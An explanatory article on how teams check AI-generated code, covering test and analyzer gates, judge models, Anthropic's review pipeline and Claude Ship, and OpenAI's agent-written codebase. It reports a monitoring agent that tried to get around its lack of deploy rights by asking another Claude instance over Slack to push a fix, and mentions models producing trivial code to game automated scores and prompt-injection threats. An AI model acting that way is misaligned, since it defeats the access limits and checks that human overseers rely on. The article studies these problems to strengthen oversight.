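# Governance pipelines for AI-generated code: staged checks, automatic correction and written constitutions

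## How AI-written code is checked, and why passing tests is not enough

A governance pipeline for AI-generated code is the sequence of checks that a software team runs on code written by a language model before people use it. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text, including source code. Current models work as agents. An engineer makes a request, and the agent reads the existing code, edits files, runs commands and returns a finished change. A person or a program then has to decide whether to accept the change. For most of the history of software, a colleague made that decision after reading the change.

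That arrangement is under strain. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (Farrag, 2026) cites telemetry from more than 10,000 developers in which merged changes rose 98% and review time rose 91%, while organization-wide measures of delivery stayed flat. These figures are second-hand and show only that the trends occurred together, not what caused them. They are consistent with *Rethinking Software Engineering for Agentic AI Systems* (Alenezi, 2026), a review of 23 studies, which concludes that verification has replaced writing code as the slow step in software development. Teams have responded by giving part of the checking to programs and other models.

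A gate is a check that a change must pass before it moves on. A false acceptance occurs when a gate lets incorrect code through, and a false rejection occurs when it blocks correct code.

### From request to release

Suppose a company wants to let customers download their invoices. An engineer asks a coding agent for a web page that takes an invoice number and returns the invoice. The agent writes code that looks up the number in the database, turns the record into a PDF and sends it. The code never checks that the invoice belongs to the customer who asked for it, so anyone with an account can enter other numbers and read other customers' invoices. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of types of software weakness, lists this fault as "authorization bypass through a user-controlled key".

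The problem started with the request, which did not mention ownership because the engineer took it for granted. Farrag argues that loose specifications like this one limit the dependability of AI-assisted software more than any weakness in the models does. The evidence is a literature review and a four-month pilot with three teams, so the claim is better read as a thesis than as a result. Still, a gate can only check code against written requirements, and nobody had written this one down.

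The first check is compilation. A compiler translates source code into a form that the machine can run, and it rejects code that breaks the rules of the language, such as a missing bracket, a call to a function that does not exist, or a number where the program has declared a date. Languages such as Python have no separate compilation step of this kind, so teams often add a type checker for the same purpose. These checks are quick and repeatable, but they cover only the code's form, and the invoice page compiles. Hadley (2026), whose *CANONIC* uses the compiler as a model for governing documents, acknowledges that a program whose types all fit can still compute a wrong answer.

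The agent then opens a pull request, a proposed change to the shared codebase that stays open for review until someone merges it. This triggers continuous integration (CI), the automated builds, tests and scans that run on each proposed change. A test runs the code on a chosen input and compares the outcome with the expected one. For the invoice page, a test might log in as one customer, request that customer's own invoice and confirm that a PDF comes back. The code passes this test. Only a test that logs in as a second customer and requests the first one's invoice would expose the fault, and an agent that overlooked ownership in the code may well overlook it in the tests too. Tests can also block good code. For example, a test that checks for the exact wording of an error message will fail any version that words it differently.

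A static analyzer looks for faults in code without running it, so it can check paths that no test exercises. Some of its rules match simple patterns, such as a password in the source text. Others trace data through the program, for instance from a web form to a database query, to find places where an attacker could insert commands. But a general-purpose analyzer has no rule about who owns an invoice, because that is a fact about the business. Reducing analyzer warnings is also a poor sole goal for improving code. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies, found fixes that cleared the analyzer's warnings but did not satisfy reviewers. It also found models that had learned to write trivial code when their training rewarded a single automated score.

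Next, a judge model, which is a language model that scores or accepts model-written code, reads the change. It is the first automated gate in the sequence that can take account of what the code is for. Given the request and the code, it may report that the page lacks an ownership check, but it may also miss this. Its verdict can vary between runs, and Kadam points to research showing that the length of an answer distorts such judges' scores. A judge from the same model family as the model that wrote the code may also have the same gaps.

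A human reviewer knows things that the files do not contain, such as what the company has promised its customers or whether the feature should exist. But reviewers have limited attention, and they may also trust the code too much. Kadam cites a user study by Perry and colleagues in which people with an AI assistant wrote significantly less secure code than people without one, and were more likely to believe their code was secure.

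After release, monitoring programs record error rates, response times and traffic. When a figure leaves its normal range, they alert an engineer or restore the previous version. Monitoring is the only stage that covers real use, and it works only once the faulty code is running. It finds crashes easily, but the invoice fault doesn't cause one. Each stolen invoice is recorded as a successful download, so only a rule that looks for one account fetching long runs of invoice numbers would raise an alarm.

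When a gate blocks a change before release, the findings can go to a person or back to the model that wrote the code. In a correction loop, a program or a judge model checks the code and the coding model revises it based on the findings. This repeats until the code passes or the budget runs out. Some findings are more helpful than others. A compiler error includes a line number, and a failed test includes an input and an output, but a judge model's comment may be vague or wrong.

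### Working code and acceptable code

The invoice page would probably have counted as solved on many coding benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing models, because many of them grade by tests alone. SWE-bench Verified, the most cited benchmark for work on whole repositories, takes reported problems from open-source projects and accepts a patch when the project's tests pass. Kadam records a top score of 97% on 1 September 2026. OpenAI had stopped using the benchmark in February, saying it was increasingly contaminated, meaning that models had seen its problems or their solutions in training.

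METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, found in *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) that maintainers would decline to merge roughly half of the AI-written patches that had passed SWE-bench's tests, even after adjusting for noise in the maintainers' decisions. The agents dated from mid-2024 to the second half of 2025. They had no chance to revise their work in response to comments, as a human contributor would, so METR does not treat the result as a fundamental limit on ability. The result is a fair picture of a pipeline that has a test suite as its only gate and no correction loop.

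Security accounts for part of the gap, which *BaxBench* (2025) measured by asking models to write complete backends, the part of a web service that runs on a server and answers requests from strangers. *BaxBench* first ran functional tests and then attacked the programs with working exploits. OpenAI's o1, the best model at the time, produced correct code in 62% of cases. On average, the exploits succeeded against around half of each model's correct programs. A successful exploit is stronger evidence of a vulnerability than an analyzer's warning, which may be a false alarm. The figure is also a minimum, because a program that withstands these attacks may be vulnerable to others.

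o1 is now several generations old. Across thirteen current models Kadam found that security rises with general capability, though frontier agents still wrote working but insecure code on about four in ten tasks of a newer benchmark, SusVibes. *Assessing the Security of Using LLMs for Coding*, a 2026 report from a vendor of code scanners, gives a flatter picture. The average security pass rate was 56%, barely changed since the series began, with GPT-5.5 at 68% and six of the eleven models from summer 2026 between 50% and 53%. The vendor has an interest in the finding, and its pass rate and the *BaxBench* exploits are different instruments, so nobody should read the two sets of numbers as one trend. Both leave a large share of insecure code for later gates to catch.

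Maintainers have other reasons to refuse working code. In studies that Kadam collects, GPT-4's solutions took on average 3.12 times as long to run as the human reference solutions, and agents wrote code 2.3 times as verbose as the code in 473 open-source Python projects. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, built a benchmark to test whether a maintainer would merge an agent's pull request (Lu, Pan and colleagues, *Introducing FrontierCode*, 2026). In the second version, as described in *FrontierCode 1.1* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks benchmarks, the agent works alone on one issue in a real repository. The grading combines tests that the agent has not seen with a rubric that a maintainer wrote. The rubric covers behaviour, damage to existing functions, cleanliness of build and style, and the project's own conventions.

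Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0*, released on 27 October 2026, set a higher standard. More than 20 open-source developers built the tasks from repositories they maintain, each spending over 40 hours per task. A solution that fails a blocking criterion in the rubric scores zero, and other solutions receive a weighted total of the rubric items. The new version puts weight on what Cognition calls thoroughness, meaning correctness that an agent should infer from the request and the codebase without explicit instruction. If the request describes a bug in one part of the code and a sibling part has the same bug, a thorough agent fixes both. The missing ownership check on the invoice page is an omission of this kind.

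*Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Anthropic's own Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score, 49.1%, in the company's launch comparison of 9 November 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8% and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 41.1%, although Carbon ran at a medium effort setting and Fable at a very high one. More computation did not always raise Fable's score. At its maximum setting, Fable scored lower than at the setting just below it, and cost an average of $44.70 per task, compared with $6.72 at a lower setting called High.

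The share of Fable's patches that clear every blocking criterion is at least as large as its 49.1% score, and may be much larger, because a patch that clears them all can still lose points elsewhere. The standard is also stricter than ordinary practice, so the score is not the share of patches that maintainers would merge. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change that the project had adopted, and Cognition says its audits often found subtle edge cases in those upstream changes. The stricter standard also separates models that had scored similarly. The eight models that Cognition compared were within 11 points of one another on version 1.1 and spread over 28 points on version 2.0.

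Some evidence is more favorable to AI-assisted code. Alenezi describes a controlled experiment by Borg and colleagues with 151 professional developers, in which AI assistance cut median task time by 30.7%. Different developers then extended the resulting code without AI, and their speed and the quality of their work did not differ significantly from those of a control group. However, a professional worked with the model from the start in that experiment, while the pipelines at some companies remove that person or involve them only at the end.

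### Three uses of a constitution

If models leave out what nobody states, an obvious remedy is to state it once in a rule that applies to every task. In this field, a constitution is a standing set of such written rules for a model. The word covers three quite different mechanisms. The rule "never build a database query by pasting in text that a user typed" can illustrate all three. Code that breaks this rule lets an attacker enter commands in a field meant for a name.

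A developer can train the rule into the model. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced this approach in 2022 under the name Constitutional AI. In Hadley's summary, the model criticizes and revises its own outputs against a set of plain-language principles, and the resulting preferences then guide reinforcement learning, which rewards preferred outputs. Earlier methods had relied on human raters for those preferences. The principles end up in the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so they influence everything it writes without anyone having to repeat them. Training gives the model a tendency to follow the principles but does not guarantee that it will, and a software team that rents the model cannot change that tendency. Hadley objects that such a constitution leaves no audit trail when it changes. This is slightly overstated, since a developer can publish each version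 of the text. The harder problem is that comparing two versions does not reveal how the model's behaviour has changed.

A team can instead put the rule in the prompt, the text the model receives before it starts work. Coding agents look in the codebase for a rules file, a text file with a name such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, and read it as standing instructions. The team can edit the file in a minute and keep its full history. But the rule about queries is now one sentence in a long input, and nothing stops the agent from breaking it.

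The third mechanism is a program that enforces the rule. For example, an analyzer that traces user input into queries can run in CI and block the pull request, whether a person or an AI wrote the code. The program reliably blocks any violation it can detect, but the rule must be one that a program can check, unlike "Write clear code".

Hadley's system, which governs documents rather than code, shows what automatic enforcement of rules can and cannot do. A claim may enter the collection only if a vocabulary file defines its terms, it cites an entry in a version-controlled record, and that evidence falls within a declared period. A program can check these conditions quickly and without judgment. But Hadley notes that an author can get around them by defining terms in circles, entering an invented finding in the record and citing it, or choosing a period that favors the claim. In a test with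 methods fixed in advance and models from several providers, whether a claim met the formal requirements was statistically independent of whether it was true. An adversary also halved the catch rate of models that read for meaning by optimizing against them. Code has an advantage over prose because it can be run, but an agent could still satisfy a rule that every change must come with a test by adding a test that checks nothing.

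### The arithmetic of stacked gates

Since every gate misses something, teams put several in a row. The benefit depends on how far the gates' mistakes overlap. Take three gates with invented but plausible catch rates: tests that catch 50% of faulty changes, a static analyzer that catches 60% and a judge model that catches 70%. If they fail independently, the share of faulty changes that gets past all three is the product of the shares that each one misses:

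0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.06, or 6%.

Now suppose the judge model shares the blind spots of the model that wrote the code and catches only 20% of the faults that reach it. The share of faults that get through becomes 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.16, or 16%.

| Faulty changes remaining, out of 100 | Independent gates | Judge shares the author's blind spots |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 100 |
| After tests | 50 | 50 |
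| After static analysis | 20 | 20 |
| After model review | 6 | 16 |

Both columns can describe the same judge. Tested alone on all 100 faulty changes, it might catch 66 of the 80 that the earlier gates also catch, and 4 of the 20 that they miss. That is 70 out of 100, the advertised rate, but at the end of the pipeline the judge stops only one in five of the faults that reach it. A late gate's usefulness depends on its catch rate for faults that the earlier gates miss, and testing the gate in isolation does not measure that rate.

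False rejections also accumulate. If each of the three gates wrongly blocks 5% of good changes, independently of the others, then 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 86%, of good changes pass all three, and the pipeline blocks the other 14%. Overlap between the gates lowers this total, which would stay at 5% if all three blocked the same good changes.

The effect of these rates depends on how many changes are faulty. Suppose 200 of 1,000 changes are faulty. With independent gates, 12 faulty changes reach users, along with about 686 good ones. The gates send back roughly 302 changes, of which 114, more than a third, were good. With the judge that shares the author's blind spots, 32 faulty changes reach users. If the team doubles its output and the rates stay the same, each of these numbers doubles.

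A correction loop also changes the chance that a fault gets through, because the author revises blocked code and resubmits it. A compiler or static analyzer returns the same result on the same code every time, so it will catch a fault it caught before unless the revision disguises it. A judge model's verdict can vary. Suppose the model catches a particular fault 70% of the time, independently on each run, and the author's revisions never touch that fault. The probability that the model passes the code at least once in three submissions is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%.

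## Anthropic's internal pipeline and Claude Ship: review, repair and approval by agents

Claude writes most of Anthropic's software and reviews most of it. Since November 2026, Anthropic has also offered part of this pipeline to other companies as Claude Ship. Code must pass many checks, but models from the same family write it and do most of the reviewing, so the pipeline's effectiveness depends heavily on how much their mistakes overlap.

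*How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, by Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, describes the pipeline as of August 2026. At that time, Claude wrote about 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, and engineers shipped on average eight times as much code per quarter as they had from 2021 to 2025. The security team designed the pipeline against three threats. First, an attacker might take over an agent or mislead it with a prompt injection, which is text planted in something the agent reads so that the agent follows it as an instruction. Second, an agent might trust a poisoned third-party software package. Third, ordinary vulnerabilities now arrive in larger numbers.

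### From design to release

Review starts before anyone writes code. A project team submits its design document to a web application, and Claude compares the design with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, then lists likely weaknesses and remedies. Anthropic later connected the application to an index of its policies, past decisions and related systems for context missing from the document. Once the security team trusted Claude's risk ratings, it let project teams approve their own launches when Claude rated the risk low. Clinton considers this design review less critical than when it saved months of redevelopment, because teams can now build several prototypes of a major feature in hours.

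At the coding stage, agents rely on secure-coding guidelines that Anthropic keeps in CLAUDE.md files and in shared skills, which are sets of instructions an agent can load for a particular kind of task. When an agent discovers a new type of bug, the relevant file gets a new rule. If a reviewer found the missing ownership check on the invoice page, for example, the new rule might be "before returning a customer's record, check that it belongs to the account that asked for it", and the next agent to build a page for receipts would read it before starting. Clinton gives no figures on how often a type of bug comes back once its rule exists, but warns that the whole structure degrades if a skill becomes outdated or a discovered bug is never added to CLAUDE.md.

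At first, CLAUDE.md also told the agent to run /security-review as its last step before opening a pull request. The command looks for places where an attacker's input could enter the program and then verifies what it finds. Claude now does this kind of review while it is still writing the code. Some of Anthropic's customers use the command as a hard gate, but Anthropic puts its own in CI. The agents work on remote virtual machines that can reach only an approved list of internet destinations. This limits where an agent can send data if an injected instruction tells it to send data to an attacker.

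When a pull request opens, several agents review it, each with a narrow task and a separate context (the text the model can see). They can look up material on past incidents. Clinton prefers this to one general security agent because narrow agents focus their effort more, can catch one another's mistakes, and "do not share biases and blindspots". The claim about blind spots is too strong, because agents that run on the same model can still share its gaps, even though a separate context stops a reviewer from inheriting the code author's reasoning.

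An agent must also write a proof that its finding is valid. Clinton does not specify the form of the proof. For the invoice page, the agent might name the route, log in as one customer, request another customer's invoice number and record that the server returned the PDF. A general worry that "access control may be weak" would not meet the requirement. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) describes a related filter used by the team behind Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Some agents look for bugs in parallel, other agents vote on each finding, and the findings that pass the vote appear on the pull request in order of severity. Both filters reduce false alarms, which matters because engineers soon stop reading reviews that are often wrong. Neither filter can catch a fault that no agent suspected, and a proof requirement may discard real faults that are hard to demonstrate,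 such as one that appears only when two requests arrive at the same time.

Conventional static analyzers run alongside the agents and post their results on the pull request. Another round of testing covers invariants, which are statements that must hold whatever else the code does. Clinton's example is "user A can never read user B's data", which the invoice page violates. A company can test for an invariant once it has written it down. At Anthropic, this round also triggers extra manual reviews.

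The number of people who must approve a change depends on its risk. Anthropic sorts its code into tiers, and some entire codebases still require strict human approval. On the Claude Code team, a model reads each change and classifies it as needing approval from zero, one or two people. Changes to some paths always need human approval. *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026), a developer's critique of the process, lists billing, the auto-updater and the CI files among these paths, and notes that an agent's approval never counts as a person's. Anthropic's *Running an AI-native engineering org* also calls for human experts on legal risk, trust boundaries and security-sensitive code.

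Wang says the team's target is for most pull requests to merge with at most one human in the loop, who can be the author. The team tracks human approvals per pull request, human comments and the time a change spends waiting for a person. It treats the rates of reverts and incidents as guardrails. If they rise, the team concludes that it has only moved human work from reviewing code to repairing damage.

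Anthropic logs every automated approval by Claude with the signals and reasoning behind it, and people audit a sample weighted towards risk. Clinton does not give the sample size. As a hypothetical example, if Claude approved 1,000 changes, 10 of them faulty, and people read 50 chosen at random, the chance that they would see at least one faulty change would be about 40%. Weighting the sample towards risk improves the odds of catching dangerous code. Over months, the audit can reveal that Claude has become unreliable as a reviewer, but it will miss most individual faults.

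New review agents go through a trial period that Anthropic calls shadow mode, in which the agent writes comments and people decide whether to accept them until they trust the agent. Staff also insert malicious changes to test whether the agent notices them. The decisions to accept or reject comments show how often the agent raises false alarms, but only planted faults, or faults that surface later, show how often it misses a problem.

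After approval, the Claude Code team puts each change through a merge queue, which repeats the checks on the latest version of the code. The change then goes out behind a flag, a switch that can turn the new behaviour off without a new release. Anthropic's employees use it first, then the public gets it in stages.

Clinton describes a failure in monitoring. When an alert fires, an agent reads the production logs, looks for the cause, writes a report and sometimes drafts a fix. It can read production logs, write documents and post in company channels, but it cannot deploy anything. After a model upgrade, this agent contacted another Claude instance over Slack on its own initiative and asked that instance, which could write code, to push the fix. A human review gate caught the attempt. Clinton concludes that limits should be placed on an agent's access and actions, including its access to other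 agents, because a limit that exists only in the model's instructions may not hold. In a tier that requires no human review, access limits and automated reviewers would have to stop such an attempt.

### One pull request through Claude Ship

Anthropic announced Claude Ship on 23 November 2026 (*Introducing Claude Ship*). It combines three agents. Code Review finds faults, PR Steward repairs them, and Claude Approvals applies the team's policy on who must sign off. Code Review was already generally available, and the other two are in beta.

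Code Review runs first. Several agents read the change in the context of the whole codebase, each looking for a different class of fault. A verification step then tests each candidate finding against the code's actual behaviour, and the service removes duplicates, ranks the remaining findings and comments on the affected lines. If an agent has noticed the missing ownership check, that finding should be labelled "Important". Lesser points are labelled "Nit", and bugs that the change did not introduce are labelled "Pre-existing". In documentation from October 2026, Anthropic said the average review takes 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25.

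The team can steer the reviewer with two files, CLAUDE.md and REVIEW.md. Code Review treats a new violation of CLAUDE.md as a nit by default. REVIEW.md applies only to reviews, and the team can use it to raise that severity, list paths to skip or set a standard of evidence, such as requiring a file and line citation for any claim about behaviour. Anthropic advises keeping REVIEW.md short, because a long file dilutes the rules that matter most.

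The October version of Code Review never blocks a merge, however serious its findings. Its check on the pull request always ends as "neutral", even when a review crashes or times out, so it doesn't stop GitHub, the site that hosts the code, from merging. Once the organization reaches its monthly spending cap, Code Review skips the review and leaves a comment. A team that wants to block merges has to add a CI step that fails if there are any Important findings. The Claude Code team is stricter with its own code and blocks the merge if either the code review or the security review has an open finding.

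PR Steward then adds the ownership check in response to the finding, pushes the revision, and leaves a comment explaining what it changed and how to undo it. It also works on failed CI checks, merge conflicts and comments from people. Developers can direct it in a comment or tell it to stop, and a cautious team can choose a manual mode in which it starts only on request.

Code Review and PR Steward together form a correction loop, but a repository setting determines whether Code Review checks the Steward's repairs. Code Review can run once when the pull request opens, after every push, or only on demand. With the once-only setting, nobody reviews a repair unless a person asks for a review or another gate requires one. Running it after every push covers the repairs, but one initial review and three more after repairs would cost about $60 to $100 at the October rates.

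Such loops can also fail to converge. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that one of the Claude Code team's pull requests went through more than fifty review rounds overnight, and that a reviewer spent most of its effort on existing code rather than the change. According to paddo, the team's reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink. Customers can set a milder limit in REVIEW.md, for example by telling the reviewer to post only Important findings after the first review.

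A single developer can get much of this without an administrator. *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* (Osmani, 2026) describes the command /ship, which commits the pending changes, opens the pull request, runs a review and fixes the findings it judges valid. The command then watches the pull request for up to seven days. By default it reads comments only from the developer, people with write access and Claude's own GitHub app, which reduces the opportunity for prompt injection. It does not commit changes to files that look like secrets or set rules for agents, so a person has to commit those.

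Claude Approvals handles the last step. The team writes its policy as a list of rules in a file in the repository. A rule for the invoice page might look like this, adapted from the example in Anthropic's *Claude Approvals* documentation:

```
version: 1
mode: observe
rules:
  - purpose: "Invoice code takes two people."
    paths: ["invoices/**"]
    verdict: { claude: comments, seats: 2 }
    advisory: [claude/code_review]
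```

The rule covers every file in the invoices folder. It requires two people, one of whom can be the author, and it lets Claude comment but not approve. The last line keeps automatic code reviews running. A rule can also include a condition based on the pull request's details, such as its author, target branch or number of changed lines.

Conditions can also use classifiers. The team writes a question in plain language, such as how risky a change is or whether it affects what one customer can see about another, and a model answers it for each change. This lets a policy cover dangerous changes that file paths wouldn't reveal, such as a change to customer data in a folder with a harmless name. It also makes the number of human reviewers depend on a model's judgment, which can be wrong.

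When several rules match, Claude Approvals applies the strictest. It reads the policy from the default branch, the main line of the code, so a pull request cannot loosen the rules for its own merge. In the invoice example, the author counts as one of the two required people, and once the team enforces the policy, the check does not pass until a second person approves. When a colleague has approved and CI has passed, someone with merge rights can merge the change. Anthropic designed PR Steward to leave approving and merging to the team.

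### Observe mode and merges without a reviewer

The sample policy is set to "observe", a mode in which Claude Approvals posts the decision it would have made but approves nothing. Anthropic's *Claude Ship* product page advises teams to start in this mode and enforce the policy once its decisions match those of their reviewers. This comparison only measures agreement, so if the reviewers approve most changes at a glance, a policy that does the same will match them closely.

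The trial can also change the review process. ryanvale (2026) points out in *Claude Approvals 的 observe 模式，不等於零副作用* that, even in observe mode, automatic code reviews normally stop for a pull request when the policy file covers every file it changes, unless a matching rule names Code Review. The "advisory" line in the sample rule prevents this. The check in observe mode usually ends as neutral, which GitHub counts as a pass, so a team could see a passing check on a change that got no automatic review.

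Enforcing the policy does not guarantee that a human reads the code either. Anthropic's documentation warns of several ways a pull request can merge when nobody but its author has looked at it. The team may not have made the check required in GitHub. A rule may require one person, and the author can be that person. If a rule requires nobody and a bot wrote the change, it can merge without any human seeing it. Claude can also approve code that nothing has reviewed, because a rule that lets Claude approve does not start a code review. The policy cannot read CI results, so tests need their own required check.

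The author's role in the approval deserves particular suspicion. The /ship command opens the pull request in the developer's name, although an agent may have written all of the code. The developer then formally counts as having taken part in the approval but may not have read the change.

On GitHub, if a repository requires one approval before a merge, Claude's approving review can meet that requirement. Separation of duties, the principle that nobody should approve their own work, then depends on a model. Anthropic's training course *ai in the pr review loop* says the principle holds only if the repository requires a person's approval. It recommends requiring review from code owners, the people the repository lists as responsible for particular files.

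Permission to turn on Claude Approvals is also broad. Once the organization meets the prerequisites, anyone who can merge a policy file into the default branch can turn it on, while an owner of the organization's Claude account can turn it off everywhere. Mawer (2026), in *Claude Approvals*, finds the idea sound but objects that the permissive starter policy leaves the files that steer agents unguarded. This is a serious objection because an edit to CLAUDE.md changes how agents write later code, and an edit to REVIEW.md can add an instruction for the reviewer to skip a whole folder. Either edit may be a single harmless-looking line that a classifier could easily rate as low risk.

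Mawer also argues that classifiers should add reviewers and never remove them. Removing a reviewer by mistake lets the change through, which is worse than wasting some of a reviewer's time. Because the strictest matching rule applies, a team can do this by giving every path a baseline rule that requires a human reviewer and using classifiers only to add more.

### Testing the figures

Clinton reports that the share of pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% as the requirement for proofs increased confidence in the findings. This figure only measures how often reviewers comment, and Clinton does not define "substantive". If people used to skim many pull requests, an automated reviewer that reads every one will almost inevitably raise the share. The share would also rise if agents had begun to submit larger or more faulty changes. A better measure would count the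 comments that led the author to fix a real fault and the faults that reviewers missed.

Another of Clinton's figures comes closer to that measure. Anthropic determined that its current automated checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chat service. That is a useful gain, since the checks in place at the time had missed these bugs. But the estimate may be too high, because the review agents can look up past incidents, which should make it easier to spot the bugs that caused them. Clinton does not say whether Anthropic withheld that material for the test.

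According to paddo, the Claude Code team turns every past incident into a test case for its reviewer, and keeps a change to the reviewer's prompts, tools or model only if it raises the score. This is far better than adjusting the reviewer by feel. But a reviewer tuned on past incidents tends to do better on those than on new ones, so the score does not reliably predict how it will handle the next failure.

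The most quoted result, which covers the whole process, is that merged pull requests on the Claude Code team more than doubled between June and September 2026, while the share that the team had to revert fell by more than 40%. Wang gives both figures on Anthropic's developer blog, and the launch post for Claude Ship repeats them with the caution that Claude's review is "one layer of a broader process". The number of reverts could still have risen. For example, if the team had merged 1,000 pull requests in June and reverted 5%, it would have had 50 reverts. Doubling the merges and cutting the share by 40% would give 2,000 merges with 3% reverted, or 60 reverts, which is 20% more.

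Anthropic had no control group, and several things besides better review could have lowered the share:

- Newer models may have written better code in the first place.
- Engineers and agents may have split the same work into smaller pull requests, each less likely to need reverting. In Anthropic's main repository, which is separate from Claude Code's, daily changes rose from about 2,500 in May to more than 30,000 in September, and a twelvefold rise in four months suggests that the typical change was no longer the same kind of thing.
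- The team may have dealt with more faults in other ways. It can turn off a flag or merge a further fix, and neither counts as a revert.
- September's changes may have had less time to reveal their faults than June's.

The figures make it unlikely that the extra volume brought many obviously broken changes, but they cannot separate the effect of Code Review from that of the tests, the staged releases or the models. Anthropic could isolate it by having the new agent review a random half of its low-risk changes and comparing later incidents between the two halves. Clinton also cites Intercom, a customer-service software company that automatically approves 19% of its pull requests. Its deployments doubled while downtime from breaking changes fell by 35%, but that comparison has the same weakness.

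The little outside evidence available concerns shared blind spots. In paddo's own projects, a model from another company often reviews a change after Claude has reviewed it. The logs from 20 September to 27 October 2026 contain 51 of these second reviews. In 45 of them, the second model found at least one bug that Claude then confirmed, and in 29 it found a serious one. One bug that Claude's review had missed let a user read another user's files, much like the fault in the invoice page. About a quarter of the second models' findings were wrong.

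paddo calls the result "a signal, not a benchmark", for good reasons. Claude had reviewed at medium effort, some code had changed between the two reviews, and one large pull request accounted for 12 of the 29 serious cases. The logs also lack the comparison that matters most, a second review by Claude itself, which might have found some of the same bugs. On a separate set of coding tasks, Claude Opus failed the same two tests on one change in all four runs, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon passed them every time. Those runs tested the models as authors, so they support only indirectly the idea that another Claude reviewer would have missed the same bugs.

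## OpenAI's million-line codebase: written principles turned into automatic checks

In late August 2025, a team at OpenAI started a software product in an empty repository with the rule that nobody would write any code by hand. Codex, the company's coding agent, wrote everything, including the tests, the CI configuration and the first AGENTS.md. Ryan Lopopolo, who imposed the rule, describes the results in *Harness engineering* (2026). After five months, the repository held about a million lines, the team had merged roughly 1,500 pull requests, and hundreds of OpenAI employees had used the product. The team had three engineers for much of that time and later grew to seven. Lopopolo estimates that writing the code by hand would have taken about ten times as long.

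The product was a desktop application that runs agents for office work other than programming. It contains many prompts, and about a quarter of the million lines are Markdown text, according to an interview with Lopopolo, *How PMs ship 100K lines of code at OpenAI, with Ryan Lopopolo*. In an April 2026 interview with Latent Space, *Extreme Harness Engineering for Token Billionaires*, Lopopolo says the first month and a half went ten times slower than if he had written the code himself. Whenever Codex failed at a task, the engineers asked which tool, document or check was missing and had Codex build it. Lopopolo calls this harness engineering, where the harness is everything around the model that steers and checks its work.

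### Review by agents

An engineer describes a task in a prompt, and Codex opens a pull request. Codex reviews its own change, requests further reviews from other agents, and revises the code until every agent reviewer approves. People may also review the change, but they don't have to. By April 2026, most human review happened after the merge, and Lopopolo sampled the code to see where the agents were struggling.

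Each reviewer works from a document that describes one role, such as front-end architect or reliability engineer. At first, the correction loop did not always converge, because the authoring agent gave in to every comment and the reviewers kept producing more. The team changed the prompts so that reviewers leaned towards merging and left out minor points, while the authoring agent could defer or reject a comment. A change can therefore merge even when the authoring agent has rejected a reviewer's objection. The Claude Code team dealt with a similar problem by stopping its reviewer after three rounds. Lopopolo doesn't say how often the authoring agent was wrong to reject an objection, and because Codex both writes and reviews the code, it may miss the same problems in both roles.

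### A forbidden import and its repair

Besides model reviews, the team uses linters, which are static analyzers that enforce coding rules, and had Codex write custom ones. The application divides each business domain, such as app settings, into six layers: Types, Config, Repo, Service, Runtime and UI. Dependencies between layers may run in only one direction along this sequence. Functions that many domains need, such as authentication, enter through a single interface called Providers. Linters and structural tests block every other dependency.

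Without such limits, any file can depend on any other, and an edit to one can break another far away. The first version of the application was a single package with no enforced internal boundaries, and it became "a mess", Lopopolo said in a London talk transcribed in YouTLDR's *Harness Engineering* (2026). The team then split it into 750 packages. Companies usually put off this kind of architecture until they have hundreds of engineers, but Lopopolo argues that coding agents need it early.

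The custom linters' error messages also include instructions for fixing the error. Codex runs the checks as it works, so each instruction enters its context only after it breaks the relevant rule.

Birgitta Böckeler, an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, built a similar check for an app of her own and describes it in *Maintainability sensors for coding agents* (2026), on Martin Fowler's software engineering website. The app combines chat activity with staff data. Code in its "clients" folder fetches data from outside systems, and code in its "services" folder calls the clients and combines the results. A client must never import a service. In simplified form, the rule looks like this:

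```
rule: clients-no-services
from: server/clients/
to: server/services/
severity: error
message: >
  Clients must not depend on the layer above them.
  Services get data from clients and combine it.
```

Suppose the agent has to show the department of each person who posted a message. It writes a chat client that imports the employee service and looks up the department itself. The feature works and the tests pass, but the analyzer finds an import that leads from clients to services and prints the error with its message. The agent deletes the import, so the chat client returns only messages, and writes a service that calls the chat client and the employee client and joins their results. The check then passes. A bare "forbidden import" error would have flagged the same line, but the agent might have copied the lookup code into the chat client, which would clear the error but leave two versions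 of the lookup to maintain.

Böckeler's agent broke the dependency rules a handful of times after she introduced them and used the feedback to correct itself. Among her other lint rules, she had forgotten to write repair guidance for the limit on a function's complexity, and this was the only limit that the agent frequently raised instead of improving the code. This suggests that the wording of an error message matters, though the evidence comes from one app and complexity may be harder to reduce.

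Import rules can only catch problems that are visible in imports, file names and folders. Böckeler later had a model review the design of the same app, and it found misplaced authentication code that the import rules had not caught. The code was in a module that was only supposed to connect other modules, and it fell back to mock data when a user was not logged in.

The invoice page with the missing ownership check could also satisfy every layer rule. But a team that had thought of the requirement could build it into the code's structure, with a single function for fetching invoices that requires both an account and an invoice number, and a linter rule that blocks any other access to the invoice table. An agent could then no longer leave out the account, although it could still pass the wrong one.

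### From a manual to a map, and from a map to code

The team first tried to put its guidance in one large AGENTS.md, and Lopopolo gives four reasons why this failed. The file took up context that the agent needed for the task and the code. It marked so much as important that the agent could not tell which rules mattered. It went out of date quickly, and people stopped maintaining it. Its length and single-file format also made it hard to check automatically for gaps or stale rules. The team drew these conclusions from experience and, unlike the controlled tests of rules files, had no comparison groups.

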